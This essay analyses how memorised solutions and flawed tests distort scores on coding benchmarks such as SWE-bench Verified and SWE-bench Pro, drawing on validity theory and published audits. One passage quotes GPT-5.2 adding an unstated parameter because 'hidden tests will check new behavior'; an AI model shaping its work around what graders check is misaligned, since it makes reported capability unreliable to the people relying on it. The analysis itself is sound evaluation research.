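A score can be too high even if the model reasons well. The tests for one Django task in SWE-bench Verified require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. When OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 attempted the task, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. Even an excellent programmer could hardly have deduced the name, so needing to remember it doesn't mean the model reasons badly. But the pass still overstates how well the model would do on a bug whose fix nobody has published yet.

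Weak reasoning can also go unnoticed when the model has never seen a copy of the task. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on equivalent versions of half the tasks in a benchmark and then tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the other half rose by 7 points on MBPP and by about 20 on MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems. Scores on related benchmarks mostly didn't improve, so the model seems to have improved at the benchmark without gaining much of the wider skill. The evidence for MuSR is weaker than it looks, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark. Still, a search for copies of the individual tasks could easily miss this kind of gain. Multiplying exposure share by recall advantage can also underestimate the problem, since exposure to some tasks may raise scores on the rest.

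### What the evidence should show

If the sampling argument is right, models should pass more of the tasks they have seen than of equally hard tasks they haven't. Their scores should also fall when a benchmark adds tasks of the same kind that appeared after their training ended. The effect should also depend on the training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* found, with small models and maths problems, that further training on fresh data weakened the effect. If the recall advantage were close to zero, as it was for the family medicine candidates, exposure would hardly distort the score even if every solution were public.

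If the process argument is right, a model that depends on recall should often write the old solution when a task looks like a well-known one but requires the code to do something different. A model that has memorised the old solution but can also work out a new one should solve the altered task about as often as any other new task of that difficulty. Wrong answers that contain the solution to the original task would be much stronger evidence of dependence on recall than a lower pass rate alone, because the altered task might simply be harder.

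## The view that it depends on what the score is used to claim

On a third view, nobody can say whether memorised solutions make a benchmark invalid until someone states what the score is supposed to show. A defender who points out that recalled code works and a critic who distrusts the score may both be right, because they draw different conclusions from the same pass rate. The defender is talking about programs the model has already written, and the critic is talking about programs it has yet to write.

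### Validity belongs to the claim

Educational researchers reached this view decades before anyone tested a language model. In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies this remark to AI. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, quotes Samuel Messick's similar definition of validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on test scores. The American professional standards, which Shepard (2016) quotes in *Evaluating test validity*, also tie validity to the interpretation of scores "for proposed uses of tests".

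Messick illustrated the point with a dictated spelling test. A child who gets the words wrong may be deaf, inattentive or unmotivated. The teacher can safely report that the child didn't spell the words correctly, but not that the child can't. Memorised code raises the opposite doubt, because a model that passed the task may not be able to pass others like it.

*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) describes a similar case in medicine. A blood test for prostate-specific antigen gives the same reading whatever the doctor wants it for. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening healthy men, partly because the level is often high when there is no cancer, which leads to needless biopsies. It is still useful for monitoring men who have been treated for prostate cancer. Whether the test is valid therefore depends on what it is used for.

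According to Salaudeen and colleagues, if an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, that is reasonable evidence that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook. It is much weaker evidence that the system reasons as well as a human expert, since reasoning also includes common sense and adapting to new situations. The further a claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. They also cite a developer's announcement that presented SWE-bench scores as a measure of "agentic coding", an ability much broader than repairing old bugs in 12 Python projects.

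Benchmark designers often give no evidence that their benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 language-model benchmarks and found such evidence in only 53.4% of the articles. Bean and colleagues also examined GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school maths problems. They judged it generally valid as a measure of school maths, although contamination had probably raised scores over time, but were less sure what it showed about logical reasoning in general.

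### From a passed test to a decision

Kane advises writing out the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision and then testing its most doubtful step. His example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide which students may start calculus. The college assumes, among other things, that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the right algebra, and that the pass mark separates students who will cope from those who won't. Cook and Hatala describe a later version of Kane's approach, whose four steps are scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision.

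Suppose a software company is thinking of buying a model to fix bugs in its own products, and reads that the model resolved 74% of the tasks in a public benchmark.

Scoring turns the model's patches into the figure of 74%. Recall does no harm at this step if the figure only records how many patches passed. If the figure is meant to measure how well the model reasoned, the process argument already applies, because a pass looks the same whether the model recalled the patch or worked it out.

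Generalisation is the step from these tasks to others of the same kind, and it is the step that the sampling argument disputes. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark's tasks as, in effect, a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks. Kane points out that when people generalise, they say "John got a 60 on the placement test" without mentioning the date, the auditorium or the professor who marked it, because they assume that none of these made a difference. Saying that a model scored 74% similarly leaves out whether it had seen the tasks before, which may have made a large difference.

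Extrapolating from benchmark tasks to the company's own work can fail even without any recall. Bean and colleagues cite AIME, a maths exam that bans calculators and therefore uses numbers that are easy to work with, so scores on it wouldn't predict how models do with larger numbers. Recall adds another difference between the benchmark and the company's work, because the company's private bugs may be much less familiar to the model than public ones.

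The decision depends on how much harm mistakes would do. An inflated score may waste some of programmers' time if they check every patch, but it may put faulty software in front of customers if nobody does.

A fault in a later step needn't affect the earlier ones. In Kane's example, the calculus lecturer might turn out to teach the necessary algebra anyway. The test would then predict poorly who will cope with calculus, but it would still measure algebra. If it turned out to measure reading skill, the conclusions about algebra and calculus would both be doubtful. Recall similarly leaves the 74% accurate as a record of what passed, but weakens every conclusion about other tasks. More evidence that the tests ran correctly wouldn't strengthen those conclusions, since nobody had doubted that step.

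### How large the error is

A little algebra shows when recall misleads the company and by how much. Let q be the exposure share in the benchmark, and u the exposure share in the company's work. Let s be the model's pass rate on tasks it has seen, and n its pass rate on tasks it hasn't. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then:

$$\text{benchmark score} = qs + (1-q)n$$

$$\text{success in use} = us + (1-u)n$$

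Subtracting the second line from the first gives the error:

$$\text{benchmark score} - \text{success in use} = (q-u)(s-n)$$

Recall is harmless if either factor is zero. The first is zero when the company's tasks are as familiar to the model as the benchmark's, and the second is zero when having seen a task doesn't help. The critic's formula, exposure share times recall advantage, is the special case in which the model has seen none of the company's tasks. The defender's best reply is that the error can also be negative, because a model with a good memory will do better in use than its score suggests if the company's tasks are more familiar to it than the benchmark's.

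The following numbers are invented to illustrate the formula. The models have seen 60% of the benchmark's tasks and 10% of the company's. Model A gains a lot from having seen a task, while model B gains little but is better at new ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on seen tasks (s) | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Pass rate on unseen tasks (n) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Benchmark score (q = 0.6) | 0.74 | 0.63 |
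| Success in use (u = 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.605 |
| Error | 0.20 | 0.025 |

Model A scores 11 points higher than the other model on the benchmark but 6.5 points lower on the company's work, so a company that chose by benchmark score would have bought the wrong model.

The benchmark's ranking of model A above model B might be right for another company. A overtakes B once more than two-sevenths of the tasks, or about 29%, are familiar. If 40% of a company's tasks were familiar, A would succeed on 66% of all its tasks and B on 62%.

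Error bars wouldn't reveal the problem. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 74% has a standard error of about two percentage points, a tenth of model A's error. Adding tasks with the same share of exposed tasks would shrink the error bars without reducing the error.

The formula also assumes a lot. Real work differs from a benchmark in more than familiarity, for example because customers describe bugs vaguely or the code has no tests. The gap between s and n may not all come from recall, because famous bugs may also be easier to fix. And exposure to some of a benchmark's tasks can raise the pass rate on the rest, as Spiesberger and colleagues found. If the model passes unseen benchmark tasks at a higher rate, n′, than unseen tasks elsewhere, the error has another term:

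$$(q-u)(s-n) + (1-q)(n'-n)$$

With their 7-point rise on MBPP and an exposure share of 60%, this would add 0.4 × 7, or nearly three points.

### Working code and new tasks

Recall has no effect on the claim that a particular piece of code works. That claim is about a program that already exists, so neither exposure share matters, and adequate tests are all it needs. Someone with a common bug may even benefit from the model's memory. Renzullo, Reiter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Program Repair*, accept that memorisation may help to repair duplicates of bugs a model has seen, but object to it where people expect the model to generalise.

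Recall most undermines the claim that a model can solve new tasks, because none of those tasks is familiar. When u is zero, model A's error grows from 20 points to 24, so it scores 74% when its true rate is 50%. Kane cites an old rule from science teaching that questions must present new situations to measure comprehension and not just recall. A benchmark can support the claim if its tasks are new to the model, or if its designers show that having seen them makes little difference. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some tasks unpublished for this purpose.

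Saying that a model *reasons* about code is an even stronger claim. Bean and colleagues suggest defining a disputed ability partly by what it is not, and give the example that repeating memorised answers isn't reasoning. They add that for many abilities, how a model reaches an answer matters as much as whether the answer is right. A good pass rate on unseen tasks would therefore establish that a model solves such tasks, but calling this reasoning would also require evidence of how it solves them.

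### Comparing models and tracking progress

A comparison can be wrong even when recall inflates every score, though people often assume otherwise. The errors cancel out if the models have the same exposure share and the same recall advantage. Models A and B have the same exposure share, but their recall advantages differ enough to reverse their ranking.

Models of equal ability can also score differently if they have seen different shares of the benchmark's tasks. A second copy of model A that had seen only 20% of the tasks would score 58% instead of 74%, although the two would do equally well on anything new. This is a realistic worry when the models come from different companies, because outsiders can't inspect how their training data differ. A developer who compares two sets of instructions for a single model can trust the comparison more, because the model has seen the same tasks both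 times.

Comparisons also need ordinary statistical care, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

A claim that models are improving relies on comparing scores over time, so it fails if exposure changed between those scores. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped reporting it. With a recall advantage as large as model A's, an increase in exposure from 45% to 60% of the tasks would produce that six-point rise without any improvement on new tasks. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had identified as almost impossible. Those tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the six-point rise. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't show where the rise came from, but 30 additional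 suspicious passes could account for all of it.

A benchmark with memorised solutions can still be good evidence that models improved a lot over several years, even if it is poor evidence that they improved in the last six months. Claude 2 resolved under 2% of the original SWE-bench, whose fixes were already public, and later models resolved about three-quarters of the Verified subset. The subset is easier to score well on and newer models may remember more, but recall alone can't easily explain so large a rise. OpenAI itself believes that SWE-bench Verified was at first a strong signal of progress.

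### Safety thresholds

Some developers and governments also use coding scores to decide when a model needs extra precautions. OpenAI tracks abilities that could lead to severe harm under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. When it retired SWE-bench Verified, it described tracking and forecasting progress in autonomous software engineering as an important part of that policy. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Developers of those models have considerably more legal obligations.

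Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model can do 60% of some kind of work. Both models in the example score above 60% on the benchmark, but only model B reaches that level in use, so model A sets off a false alarm. That may be the safer mistake, but it may delay a harmless model, and staff who have seen several false alarms may dismiss a real warning as memorisation. A company that wants to avoid extra obligations also has a motive to attribute a high score to memorisation.

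Exposure is much less of a problem for the claim that a model is *below* a threshold. If a model has seen many of the tasks and still scores badly, it will probably do even worse on new ones. In terms of the formula, the score is an upper limit on success in use, as long as the benchmark is at least as familiar to the model as the real work and having seen a task doesn't make the model worse at it. A low score on a contaminated benchmark may therefore offer some reassurance that a model isn't dangerous, even if a high score couldn't show that it is.

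A low score is less reassuring if the benchmark has other faults that lower scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 didn't solve consistently, and found that 35.5% had tests that required particular details of the original fix and so rejected many correct ones. Such tests make a model look less capable than it is. A low score also offers little reassurance if the evaluators didn't get the model to do its best.

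The answer also depends on which danger is being assessed. An evaluator worried that a model could carry out original research without supervision needs to know how well it does on new tasks. But if the model could help someone attack computers with known weaknesses, a remembered method of attack is as harmful as a newly invented one, so an evaluator who removed every familiar task would underestimate the risk.

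### Can any score be excused?

An obvious objection is that this view lets anybody defend a bad benchmark by claiming less for it. A developer whose model had seen every solution in SWE-bench could say that the score was only meant to describe those tasks. The theory seems to encourage this, since Salaudeen and colleagues want people to draw narrower claims from imperfect measurements, and Kane allows researchers to change an interpretation to fit the evidence.

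A developer can retreat to a narrower claim, but the score then loses most of its value. Kane discusses a test that asks questions about a passage of text. Someone can read the scores as a measure of skill at answering such questions, of reading comprehension, or of intelligence. He thinks the first reading is likely to be more solid than the broader ones, though perhaps less interesting. The corresponding claim about SWE-bench is that a model passed a particular set of tasks, all of which already had fixes. That claim would also be true of a table that stored the gold patches. A developer who claims only this can no longer use the score to say that the model is better than its rivals or last year's model.

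The developer also cannot make the broad claim and defend only the narrow one. Cook and Hatala want evaluators to state the intended interpretation and use before they collect evidence, much as a scientist states a hypothesis. A developer who prints a SWE-bench score next to the words "agentic coding" in an announcement has already made a broad claim, and readers will act on it even if the footnotes narrow it.

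The case is harder when a developer describes a score carefully and a customer reads too much into it. Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns: whether evidence supports the intended meaning of a score and whether it supports the intended use. If these are separated, the developer's description may be sound even though the customer's purchase isn't, and the developer should have to justify the description and the customer the purchase.

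On a rival view, a test is valid if differences in the ability it is meant to measure cause the differences in scores. Validity is then a property of the test and doesn't depend on what the scores are used to claim. Recall is a problem on this view too, because the two copies of model A score 16 points apart with no difference in ability. Supporters of this view must also say which ability the test is meant to measure, so they still have to make a claim. The two views will often agree in practice, and someone who calls SWE-bench "invalid" may mean that it no longer supports the claims people usually make with it.

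A more serious weakness is that the verdict depends on quantities that few people know. Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't work out q, and most companies have never measured u. A developer could make a broad claim and challenge critics to disprove it. Cook and Hatala's principle that riskier decisions need stronger evidence puts the burden of proof on whoever relies on the score. A programmer choosing an assistant for a hobby project can reasonably rely on a doubtful benchmark, but a hospital that wants a model to maintain its software unsupervised should first test the model on faults in that software that have no published fix.

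## Does passing the tests show that the recalled code is right?

The view that memorisation is harmless relies on the fact that adequate tests show a program works, wherever it came from. But contributors wrote most of the tests in repair benchmarks to check one particular fix, not every possible fix. Such tests can reject correct code and accept incorrect code. A model that has memorised the original fix has an advantage in both cases.

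### Tests that reject correct fixes

For its audit of SWE-bench Verified, published in February 2026, OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers independently review each of the 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the original fix, and OpenAI calls these tests narrow. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for functions that the description doesn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

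The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason a model keeps failing. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of all 500. The true share may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

One of the narrow cases comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, the notes in a program that state what kind of value a variable should hold. The contributor's fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the description. A model could fix the diagrams correctly with a function called `read_type_hint`, and the tests would still stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

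One task from SymPy, an algebra library, has wide tests, which check more than the task description covers. The original pull request fixed three bugs in one function, but the description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated how common such tests are across the benchmark. They gave two language models the description and tests of every task and asked whether a competent developer could write a reasonable, correct fix that would fail. They flagged a task only if both models answered yes. On tasks that people had already judged, this method caught 89% of the unfair ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. It flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 23%. In one flagged task, a date form in Django crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The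 issue requires only that the crash be fixed, but the tests require the form to return the exact text "0-0-0".

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests that looked too strict, and reran 2,186 patches from the 30 highest-scoring entries on the public leaderboard that had failed them. Of these, 61% now passed. Some are probably still wrong, since a looser test also accepts wrong code. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. If all the newly passing patches on the flagged tasks were correct, each entry would gain between 33 and 60 tasks, or up to 12 percentage points, so strict tests lowered the entries' scores by at most that much.

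### Passing because of a remembered detail

Narrow tests make a model's memory useful in a way that has little to do with writing good code. The clearest case is the Django task whose tests require an unstated `edit_only` parameter. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and that the code it was given might be older than that. It decided to add the parameter anyway, writing "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

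If another model solved the same problem equally well but called its parameter `no_new_items`, its code would fail the tests, although a user would have no reason to prefer either version. Recalled code can therefore pass where a sound independent solution fails. This is a difficulty for the view that memorisation is harmless, even though the recalled code is right, because the tests are supposed to measure whether code works.

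In the earlier formula, narrow tests increase the recall advantage even when skill is the same. If nobody could pass the 82 faulty tasks without knowing the original fix, a perfect programmer who had never seen the projects would score at most 84% on SWE-bench Verified. The best published score was 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, so little room was left for progress without guessing or remembering.

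In practice the limit isn't strict, because a model can sometimes guess what the tests require. On average, the top 30 entries solved 31% of the flagged tasks, about 36 each, and 88% of the others. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent which passes such a test must have guessed the detail, inferred it from the repository or recalled it from training. The models probably passed some of these tests by following convention. In the final validation set, the judges wrongly flagged four tasks that people had rated as fair, and nearly all the top entries had made the choices those tests required. The study doesn't estimate how many of the other passes came from memory.

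### Getting models to recite the fixes

OpenAI also looked for direct evidence that models remembered the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the description, gold patch and tests for each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had 15 turns to try different approaches. One model graded how much each reply revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three of the questioned models reproduced the original fix, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks.

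The published examples aren't equally convincing. Gemini received only a task's ID, `django__django-11099`, which contains no information about the bug. It supplied the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change, which it could hardly have guessed. GPT-5.2 received a hint that Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Its answer also checked for a missing password, as the gold patch does, though the hint didn't mention passwords.

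The evidence about Claude is weaker. Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library, word for word. But the fix *deleted* those lines, so they were in Astropy's public code before anyone fixed the bug. The question had also already described what the fix changed. Claude had clearly memorised part of Astropy, but it could have done so without seeing the fix.

OpenAI doesn't report how many fixes it extracted, so the exercise gives no estimate of the exposure share. And a model that recites a fix after persistent questioning may not use it when working on the task normally. But OpenAI considered the leaks and the faulty tests serious enough to recommend that other developers also stop reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

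### Wrong code that passes

Tests can also be too weak. In 2023 the EvalPlus project extended HumanEval's tests 80-fold to show that the original tests were insufficient. Repository benchmarks still have this problem. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) points out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original contributor changed. A patch can break something that those files don't cover and still count as a solution.

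UTBoost, a 2025 project, used language models to write extra tests and found 345 wrong patches that SWE-bench had accepted. On the Verified subset, it caught errors in only 10 of the 500 tasks. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) searched more aggressively by having a model write tests for code near the fix that the existing tests never ran. The model also wrote faulty variants of the gold patch that still passed the existing tests, then added tests to catch them.

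The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed, or about one in five. The top entry fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Of 100 rejected patches that the researchers examined by hand, 47 contained faulty logic and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

The stronger tests can't reject a recalled gold patch, because Yu and colleagues kept only tests that the gold patch passes. Suppose one model passes 80 tasks by reciting gold patches and another passes 80 with its own code. If the stronger tests reject a fifth of the second model's patches, its score falls to 64 while the first model's stays at 80. Stronger tests measure correctness better, but they can also make a benchmark more favourable to recall.

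Tests can also become too narrow when they are based on one fix. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 tasks required details of the gold patch, and corrected those tests by hand. Their main example of a wrong patch is also debatable. A Django issue asks for a change in how Django passes a database password to another program. The gold patch also converts the password to text, which 25 patches that passed the original tests don't do. Those patches would fail if someone set the password to a number, so the researchers count them as wrong. But the original test used only text passwords, and someone could reasonably object that the issue was about something else.

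### Remembered bugs

The remembered code has so far been a correct fix, but public repositories also contain the code from before the fix, and a model can memorise that too. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) took 546 bugs from open-source Java projects and gave models all the code in the file up to the faulty line. GPT-4o's output exactly matched the corrected line 151 times and the historical bug 152 times. Another 32 of its answers were closer to the bug than to the fix.

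In one case, a program needed to trace the outlines of two shapes, `p1` and `p2`. The original programmer had typed `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake. If such a function compares the shapes, a test with two identical shapes will pass, because tracing the first shape twice gives the same result as tracing both.

A model could make an identical mistake without remembering it, since `p1` is an easy slip. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, therefore checked whether the buggy and corrected versions of 16,899 short pieces of Java appeared in a public training collection. The models reproduced the bug more often than the fix even when the collection contained neither, so some of the bugs were natural mistakes. They reproduced the bug most often when the collection contained only the bug, and having only the fix there helped little. This is good evidence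 that exposure to a bug makes models more likely to repeat it, although the models were small and the researchers compared text without running the code.

A remembered bug is also more likely than a random error to get past tests. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that the bugs in their collection had already got past unit testing, and perhaps code review. In SWE-bench, the fail-to-pass tests catch the bug that a task is about, because they fail on the old code by design. They are not guaranteed to catch a different old bug that a model introduces while writing its fix.

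### Right or wrong, pass or fail

A model can pass one task in SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that OpenAI recommended as a replacement, by remembering faulty code, but it will fail if it remembers the corrected version. The task comes from Flipt, a program that switches features of other software on and off. Flipt's "is not one of" operator should return true when a value is missing from a list. The original version did the opposite, and the developers corrected it later. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the benchmark uses the original tests. Those tests check whether 3 is missing from the list 5, 3.14159, 4, and accept only "false", although the correct answer is "true".

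Recalled code can therefore end up in any of four positions:

| | Passes the tests | Fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Right code** | The model recalls the original fix, perhaps with an unstated detail such as `edit_only`. | The model recalls Flipt's later correction, but the tests require the old mistake. |
| **Wrong code** | The model recalls Flipt's faulty original, or an old bug that weak tests miss. | The model recalls an old bug that the tests catch, or only part of a solution. |

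A defender can reasonably argue that a recalled gold patch will usually belong in the top left, because the project's maintainers reviewed and merged it, and their review is often better evidence that it works than a handful of tests. A complete copy of a merged fix may therefore deserve more trust than new code that passes the same tests. But an evaluator can rely on that review only after establishing that the model's code is the merged fix, which passing the tests doesn't show.

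### Whether SWE-bench Pro is better

SWE-bench Pro was designed to make recall less useful. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*, it has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, of which 731 are public and the rest are held back or come from private companies. The public tasks come from projects with strong copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions to share the code on the same terms. The designers expected these licences to make model developers less likely to train on the code. When OpenAI questioned models about the benchmark in the same way as before, it found fewer and milder leaks, and no model recited a complete gold patch.

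The grading had much the same faults as before. The LessWrong post, published the day after OpenAI's recommendation, describes an audit of 100 random tasks with help from Claude. The most common problem it found was that the tests were too lenient. One task requires a web forum to let users register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so neither checks this. A commenter who had audited the whole public set estimated that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable, partly because tests required exact class names. He complained that they measured a model's "ability to read maintainers' minds (or to have memorized them)".

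OpenAI reached a similar conclusion five months later, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined each one, with access to the repository so that they could tell a real omission from something a programmer would learn by reading nearby code. A researcher checked the agents' findings, and this review classed 200 tasks (27.4%) as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

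The faults included overly strict tests, descriptions that left out requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that checked too little. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from a library catalogue. The description specified one space, but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the description would fail.

Two other audits also reject about a third of the benchmark's tasks. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 35% of the public tasks, though the researchers had no known fair tasks from this benchmark to measure false alarms with. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the quality of the tests and kept only 461 of the 731 tasks. The VentureBeat article *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* describes an audit by Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark, that found the graders gave the wrong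 verdict on about a third of the attempts reviewed.

The audits count different things, so their agreement means less than it seems to. Some count only unfair tests, while others also count weak ones. *One to More, More to One* (2026) removed only tasks with specific, published evidence of a fault, which came to 113, or about 15%. For three of them, the benchmark's own reference solution failed when the auditors ran it through the grader, so a model that recalled that solution perfectly would have failed too.

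Harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests either. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than the 14.6-point drop on SWE-bench Verified.

These faults make the best score on SWE-bench Pro hard to interpret. A pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks is about 587 passes. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. Many of those passes may have been easy, because for about 69 tasks the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault. But even if the model passed every sound task and all 69 of these, the other 36 passes must have been on tasks with other faults, such as strict tests or misleading descriptions. The same calculation with the agents' figures gives 26.

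A model might pass such a task without remembering the original code, by guessing the expected detail or following the project's usual style, and a strict test may still accept some sound solutions. But remembering the code helps most on these tasks, and a developer can't tell from the pass rate how many of the 36 the model passed because it remembered the code.

Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, avoids the problem by using new tests instead of borrowing them from old fixes. The research group Epoch AI describes it as 113 newly written tasks in 91 open-source repositories, with handwritten checks of what the program does rather than how its author built it. The audit in *SWEPatchTest* rejected 37% of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks but only three of DeepSWE's tasks. Remembering a contributor's function names doesn't help a model pass such checks, and the tasks have no earlier public fix for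 it to recall.

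## How much does having seen a solution raise the score?

The cleanest way to measure how much having seen the solutions raises a model's score would be to train two copies of the model, only one of them on a benchmark's solutions, and compare their pass rates. This would cost far too much with a large commercial model, so researchers have run the experiment on small models and look for approximate comparisons for large ones. Their estimates range from zero to more than 40 percentage points, partly because the studies measure different things.

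### Tasks with a match in the training data

If a model's training data are public, anyone can search them for a benchmark's solutions and compare pass rates on tasks with and without a match. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* did this for HumanEval and 500 MBPP tasks. Riddell and colleagues compared each reference solution with successive passages of the training files, giving a higher score the fewer edits it would take to turn one into the other. They then rescored the 500 closest matches with a plagiarism checker that compares program structure and ignores variable names. They counted a task as seen if either score was a perfect 100.

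StarCoderBase, an open model trained on The Stack, passed 71.2% of the 104 MBPP tasks it had seen and 33.8% of the other 396. On HumanEval it passed 64.5% of the 31 tasks it had seen and 22.6% of the rest. Those gaps are 37 and 42 points. Because the model had seen only about a fifth of each benchmark, leaving out the seen tasks lowers its overall score by only about eight points on each.

The seen tasks might be easier. One MBPP solution checks that a list has no repeats by testing whether `len(data) == len(set(data))`, which is easy to write and likely to appear in other code. To check this, Riddell and colleagues looked at CodeGen-NL, a model of similar size trained on The Pile, where only two of the 104 tasks had perfect matches. CodeGen-NL passed 11.5% of the 104 tasks and 19.6% of MBPP as a whole, so the 104 weren't easier for a model that hadn't seen most of them. The same check doesn't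 work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 tasks with a match in The Pile also had one in The Stack.

It is less clear what StarCoderBase had seen. The Stack had already been filtered to remove text that matched either benchmark, so many of the remaining matches were probably ordinary programs rather than leaked copies. The plagiarism checker also made mistakes, such as giving a perfect score to a function that counts values of zero or less when the task was to count positive numbers. Some of the 37-point gap may therefore come from familiarity with similarly structured code, which is closer to reuse than to memorisation.

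Seeing the code does not always help a model. One task asks for the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on. StarCoderBase's training data contained at least ten programs similar to the solution, but the model's program added up every whole number below n. The model may never have learned to connect the code with that description. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025) found something similar when it trained code models on a benchmark's questions without the answers, or on the answers without the questions. Neither consistently raised scores, although the study measured similarity to the reference solution, not whether the code worked. Real leaks are often more useful to a model because they include both parts. Copies of HumanEval contain the descriptions along with the solutions, and pull requests on GitHub usually link to the issue they fix.

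Recent models are still being exposed to benchmarks in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one of them, MiMo, answered HumanEval's task 66 and then began writing out task 67 without being asked. It had evidently trained on the tasks in their original order. This doesn't show how much the exposure raised its score, and outsiders can repeat Riddell and colleagues' comparison only for models whose training data are public.

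### Similar tasks from elsewhere

When a model's training data is secret, researchers can compare its score on a benchmark with its score on similar tasks that it is less likely to have memorised. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models a project's name and the text of an issue, but none of the project's code, and asked which file needed to change. To answer correctly, the models needed a clue in the issue, knowledge of how the project is organised, or a memory of the fix.

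In tests by Liang and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 55% of those from seven popular projects outside SWE-bench, a gap of 21 points. The 55% comes from the paper's chart, which also shows 56% for Claude Opus 4, although the abstract says that no model exceeded 53% on the outside projects. When the researchers excluded issues that mention the file, o3 scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified and 47% on the outside projects, a gap of 23 points.

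The outside projects include PyTorch and NumPy, and their files may be harder to guess. A better comparison uses 217 mostly newer issues from SWE-bench's own projects, where knowing the project should help about as much as it does on the Verified subset. o3 scored 59% on these issues, 17 points lower than on Verified. Memory of particular tasks could explain the difference, but so could changes to the projects since the model's training. The Verified tasks also have clearer descriptions than most, because developers screened them. On 200 SWE-bench tasks from outside the Verified subset, o3 scored 69%, so screening might account for up to seven of the 17 points.

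In another test, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions that the human fix had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They measured the share of five-token sequences in the model's version that also appeared in the fixed code. For Claude Opus 4, this overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects, and 13.9% on other projects. OpenAI's o3-mini reached only 3.6% on the Verified tasks, although it had named a correct file for 68% of them.

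Much of this overlap probably comes from code that was there before the fix. A fix often changes only part of a function, so a model that remembers the buggy version will also match most of the fixed one. When Liang and colleagues compared the models' code with both versions, the Claude models' code was only a few points closer to the fixed version than to the buggy one, and the OpenAI models' code was mostly less than two points closer. This is good evidence that models had memorised parts of these projects, but much weaker evidence that they had memorised the fixes.

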